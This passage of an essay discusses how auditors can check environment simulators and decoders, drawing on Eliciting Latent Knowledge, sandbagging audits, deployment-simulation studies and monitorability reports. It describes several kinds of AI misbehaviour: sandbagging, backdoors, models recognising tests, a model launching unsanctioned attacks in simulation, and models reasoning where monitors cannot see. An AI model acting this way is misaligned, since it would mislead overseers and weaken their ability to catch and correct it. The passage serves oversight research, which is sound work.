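| Pass the state through a small set of symbols | A complete but coarse record of what moves from step to step | Lost detail, and the work of finding out what the symbols mean | A hazard shares its symbols with a harmless scene |
| Log raw events and rebuild the state later | Whatever the simulator stores when someone reruns it | Computing the run again | The rerun differs from the original |

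For a hand-built simulator, the full readable state is usually the best choice, because it takes little extra memory and the designer already knows what each variable means. Adding a log of the choices also takes little space, about 500 bytes for a thousand choices among ten cells. With the log, the starting state, the random numbers and the same version of the software, the designer can reproduce the entire run. Auditors can then rebuild detailed states for only the few runs they want to examine.

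Rebuilding a detailed record works only if the original simulator determined the missing details. If it ran on merged states that recorded only "blocked", a more detailed simulator can add people and pallets later with the right probabilities. But it would be choosing at random, after the test, whether each contact was with a person or a pallet.

Learned simulators are harder to audit because nobody has defined their variables. Liu argues for symbols because of what he calls the attribution problem. A language model describing a network's state may draw on its general knowledge to write something fluent and accurate, even if the state contains little of that information. His proposed design would show the language model only a sequence of symbols, not the original vectors, but he hasn't built that part yet. In his study of V-JEPA 2, only five of the eight available symbols were in use, so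 each symbol could carry at most 2.3 bits.

A narrow channel limits how much true information reaches the language model, but not how much unsupported detail the model adds. If it turned three such symbols into "a person reaches for a mug with their left hand", most of that detail could not have come from the symbols. Liu's symbols are also a side record, since the network continues to work with its full vectors. The game simulator IRIS is closer to the design in the table because its predictions are themselves sequences of symbols. An auditor who saves those symbols has everything that passes from one frame to the next, but still has to work out what combinations of the 512 different symbols mean.

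### When a decoder answers as a person would

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a subtler problem with decoders in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could put a screen in front of a camera so that the camera still shows a diamond. The system's internal state might represent the theft, but overseers who watch the predicted video would see nothing wrong. The overseers therefore train a second model, a "reporter", to answer questions using the internal state, but they can train it only on cases in which they know the answer.

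A reporter could get full marks in training either by translating what the state represents or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give the same answers whenever the person is right, which includes every correctly labelled training example, so more examples of the same kind can't distinguish them. The answers differ when someone puts up the screen, which is when the answer matters most.

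Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translator, such as preferring simpler or faster reporters. For each, they described a situation in which it could still favour the imitator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and didn't find one.

Compression could make the problem worse. In the 20-cell corridor, translating a typical random code takes a table of about 19 million bits. A decoder that imitates a viewer can avoid much of that work by reusing the simulator's method for turning its state into observations. Training that favours short programs would then tend to favour the imitator. This tendency is much weaker if the state has a simple layout, as in the networks that Riechers and colleagues studied, because a short program can then translate it.

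### Testing a decoder

Auditors can test a decoder by planting facts that a viewer couldn't know. In a hand-built simulator, the designer can set a hidden variable. For a learned simulator of a kitchen, researchers could supply infrared images that show which hobs are hot, while the people who label the scenes see only colour images. The researchers could prepare 20 scenes in which the hob looks the same but is hot in half of them and cold in the other half. A decoder that imitates the labellers would be right about half the time, and its chance of guessing all 20 correctly would be about one in a million.

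A decoder that makes no mistakes on 20 scenes could still have an error rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It takes about 300 scenes without a mistake to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. More importantly, researchers can plant only facts that they know how to set or measure. If they also train the decoder on these scenes, it may learn to report what a viewer with an infrared camera would see, and could then fail on a hazard that neither camera shows.

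How easy a planted fact is to find also depends on how it was planted. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in 2025 to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Jordan Taylor, introducing the institute's later report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*), remarks that problems are usually much harder to catch when the model has no introspective awareness of them. Taylor's examples include isolated backdoors, behaviours that only a special trigger sets off. The remark concerns language models under audit, but a similar difficulty seems likely in simulators, where a planted fact that affects many later predictions should be easier to decode than one that affects almost none.

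Researchers can also test a decoder by changing the part of the state that represents heat without changing what the images show. The decoder's answer should change if it is a translator and stay the same if it is an imitator. But researchers must already know which part represents heat, which is what they wanted the decoder for. A large change may also produce a state that never occurred in training, where neither the simulator nor the decoder is reliable.

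An auditor of a simulator can also run a check that the vault's owners can't. If a pan hides the hob, the auditor can copy the state, simulate someone lifting the pan in the copy, and look at the resulting images. This leaves the original run unaffected, and nobody has to read the state. Each question takes one short extra run. The check reveals only what some simulated action can bring into view, and only if the simulator kept the fact in its state and predicts the result correctly.

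### Audits of text environments

Tests of language-model agents avoid most of these difficulties because their environments consist largely of text. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent real use and are easy to recognise as tests. It proposes replaying past conversations instead. OpenAI removes the last response from a conversation with an older model and has the new model write another. The environment's state is the conversation up to that point, which anyone with access can read.

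OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million de-identified conversations. The researchers estimated how often models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and recorded their predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release. Across the models they studied, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and nearly 100 per cent of traditional tests.

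This is a rare case in which researchers checked a simulator's forecasts against what happened later. To separate errors in the simulation from changes in how people use a new model, they also simulated a model already in use and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from the simulated environment.

Agents that write software are the hardest to simulate, since the results of their actions depend on files and websites as well as on the conversation. OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools, and a judge tried to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original run, the files as they were at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some outside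 sources. The rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge were guessing. The conversation, though readable, had not contained enough information to simulate the environment realistically.

The judge tested only whether the runs looked real. If an agent deletes a file, the simulator can return a convincing confirmation without recording whether anybody had another copy. An auditor who cares whether other copies existed needs a separate record of them. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

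Outside auditors usually lack access to private conversations. When OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method was still useful for spotting large changes.

Auditors can also invent the entire environment. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri to simulate cybersecurity tests in which every action and its result were fictional. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Since the environment was text, auditors could read what the model attempted and what it was told had happened, but they couldn't tell from the text whether a real network would have responded the same way.

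### Work on the audited model

Most recent work on oversight concerns the agent under test, not its environment. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, NGOs and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four places to look for signs of trouble (a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other agents), but the state of a test environment isn't among them.

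Taylor and colleagues' discussion of memory is the closest parallel. Today's AI systems store their memories as text, which people can read, but Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store them as vectors. Auditors would face the same difficulty if an environment simulator moved from a written record to a learned state. Decoders for compact environment states depend on methods for examining a model's internals, which the report describes as promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced techniques are still experimental.

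By December, the institute had tracked these properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

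Neither study examined environment states, but their findings make those states more important to auditors. If auditors can learn less from an agent's reasoning, they have to rely more on what it did, and a legible environment shows what its actions led to. The findings may also apply to a language model that simulates the environment. A more capable model could work out more of the situation without writing it down, which would make its text a less complete record of the state.

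Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to train a model that answers questions about other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) treats the audited model as the environment. The actions are prompts, further training and changes to the model's internal activity, and the observations are its outputs and internal activity. The oversight model would turn a question into a short program that anyone can rerun. To check for sandbagging, for example, the program gives a model the same tasks with and without a label calling them a safety test. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the label lowers the average score by more than 1.5 points.

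Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running each program supplies the true result. That is right about what the program measures, but whether a gap of 1.5 points amounts to sandbagging is a matter of interpretation, and the score depends on the model that gives it. Steinhardt's plan is about audited models, but it could also apply to a learned simulator, which is a network that researchers can prompt, alter and measure. A program could copy a simulated kitchen's state, lift the pan in the copy and report whether the hob was glowing. An auditor could then rerun the program instead of trusting a decoder's description.
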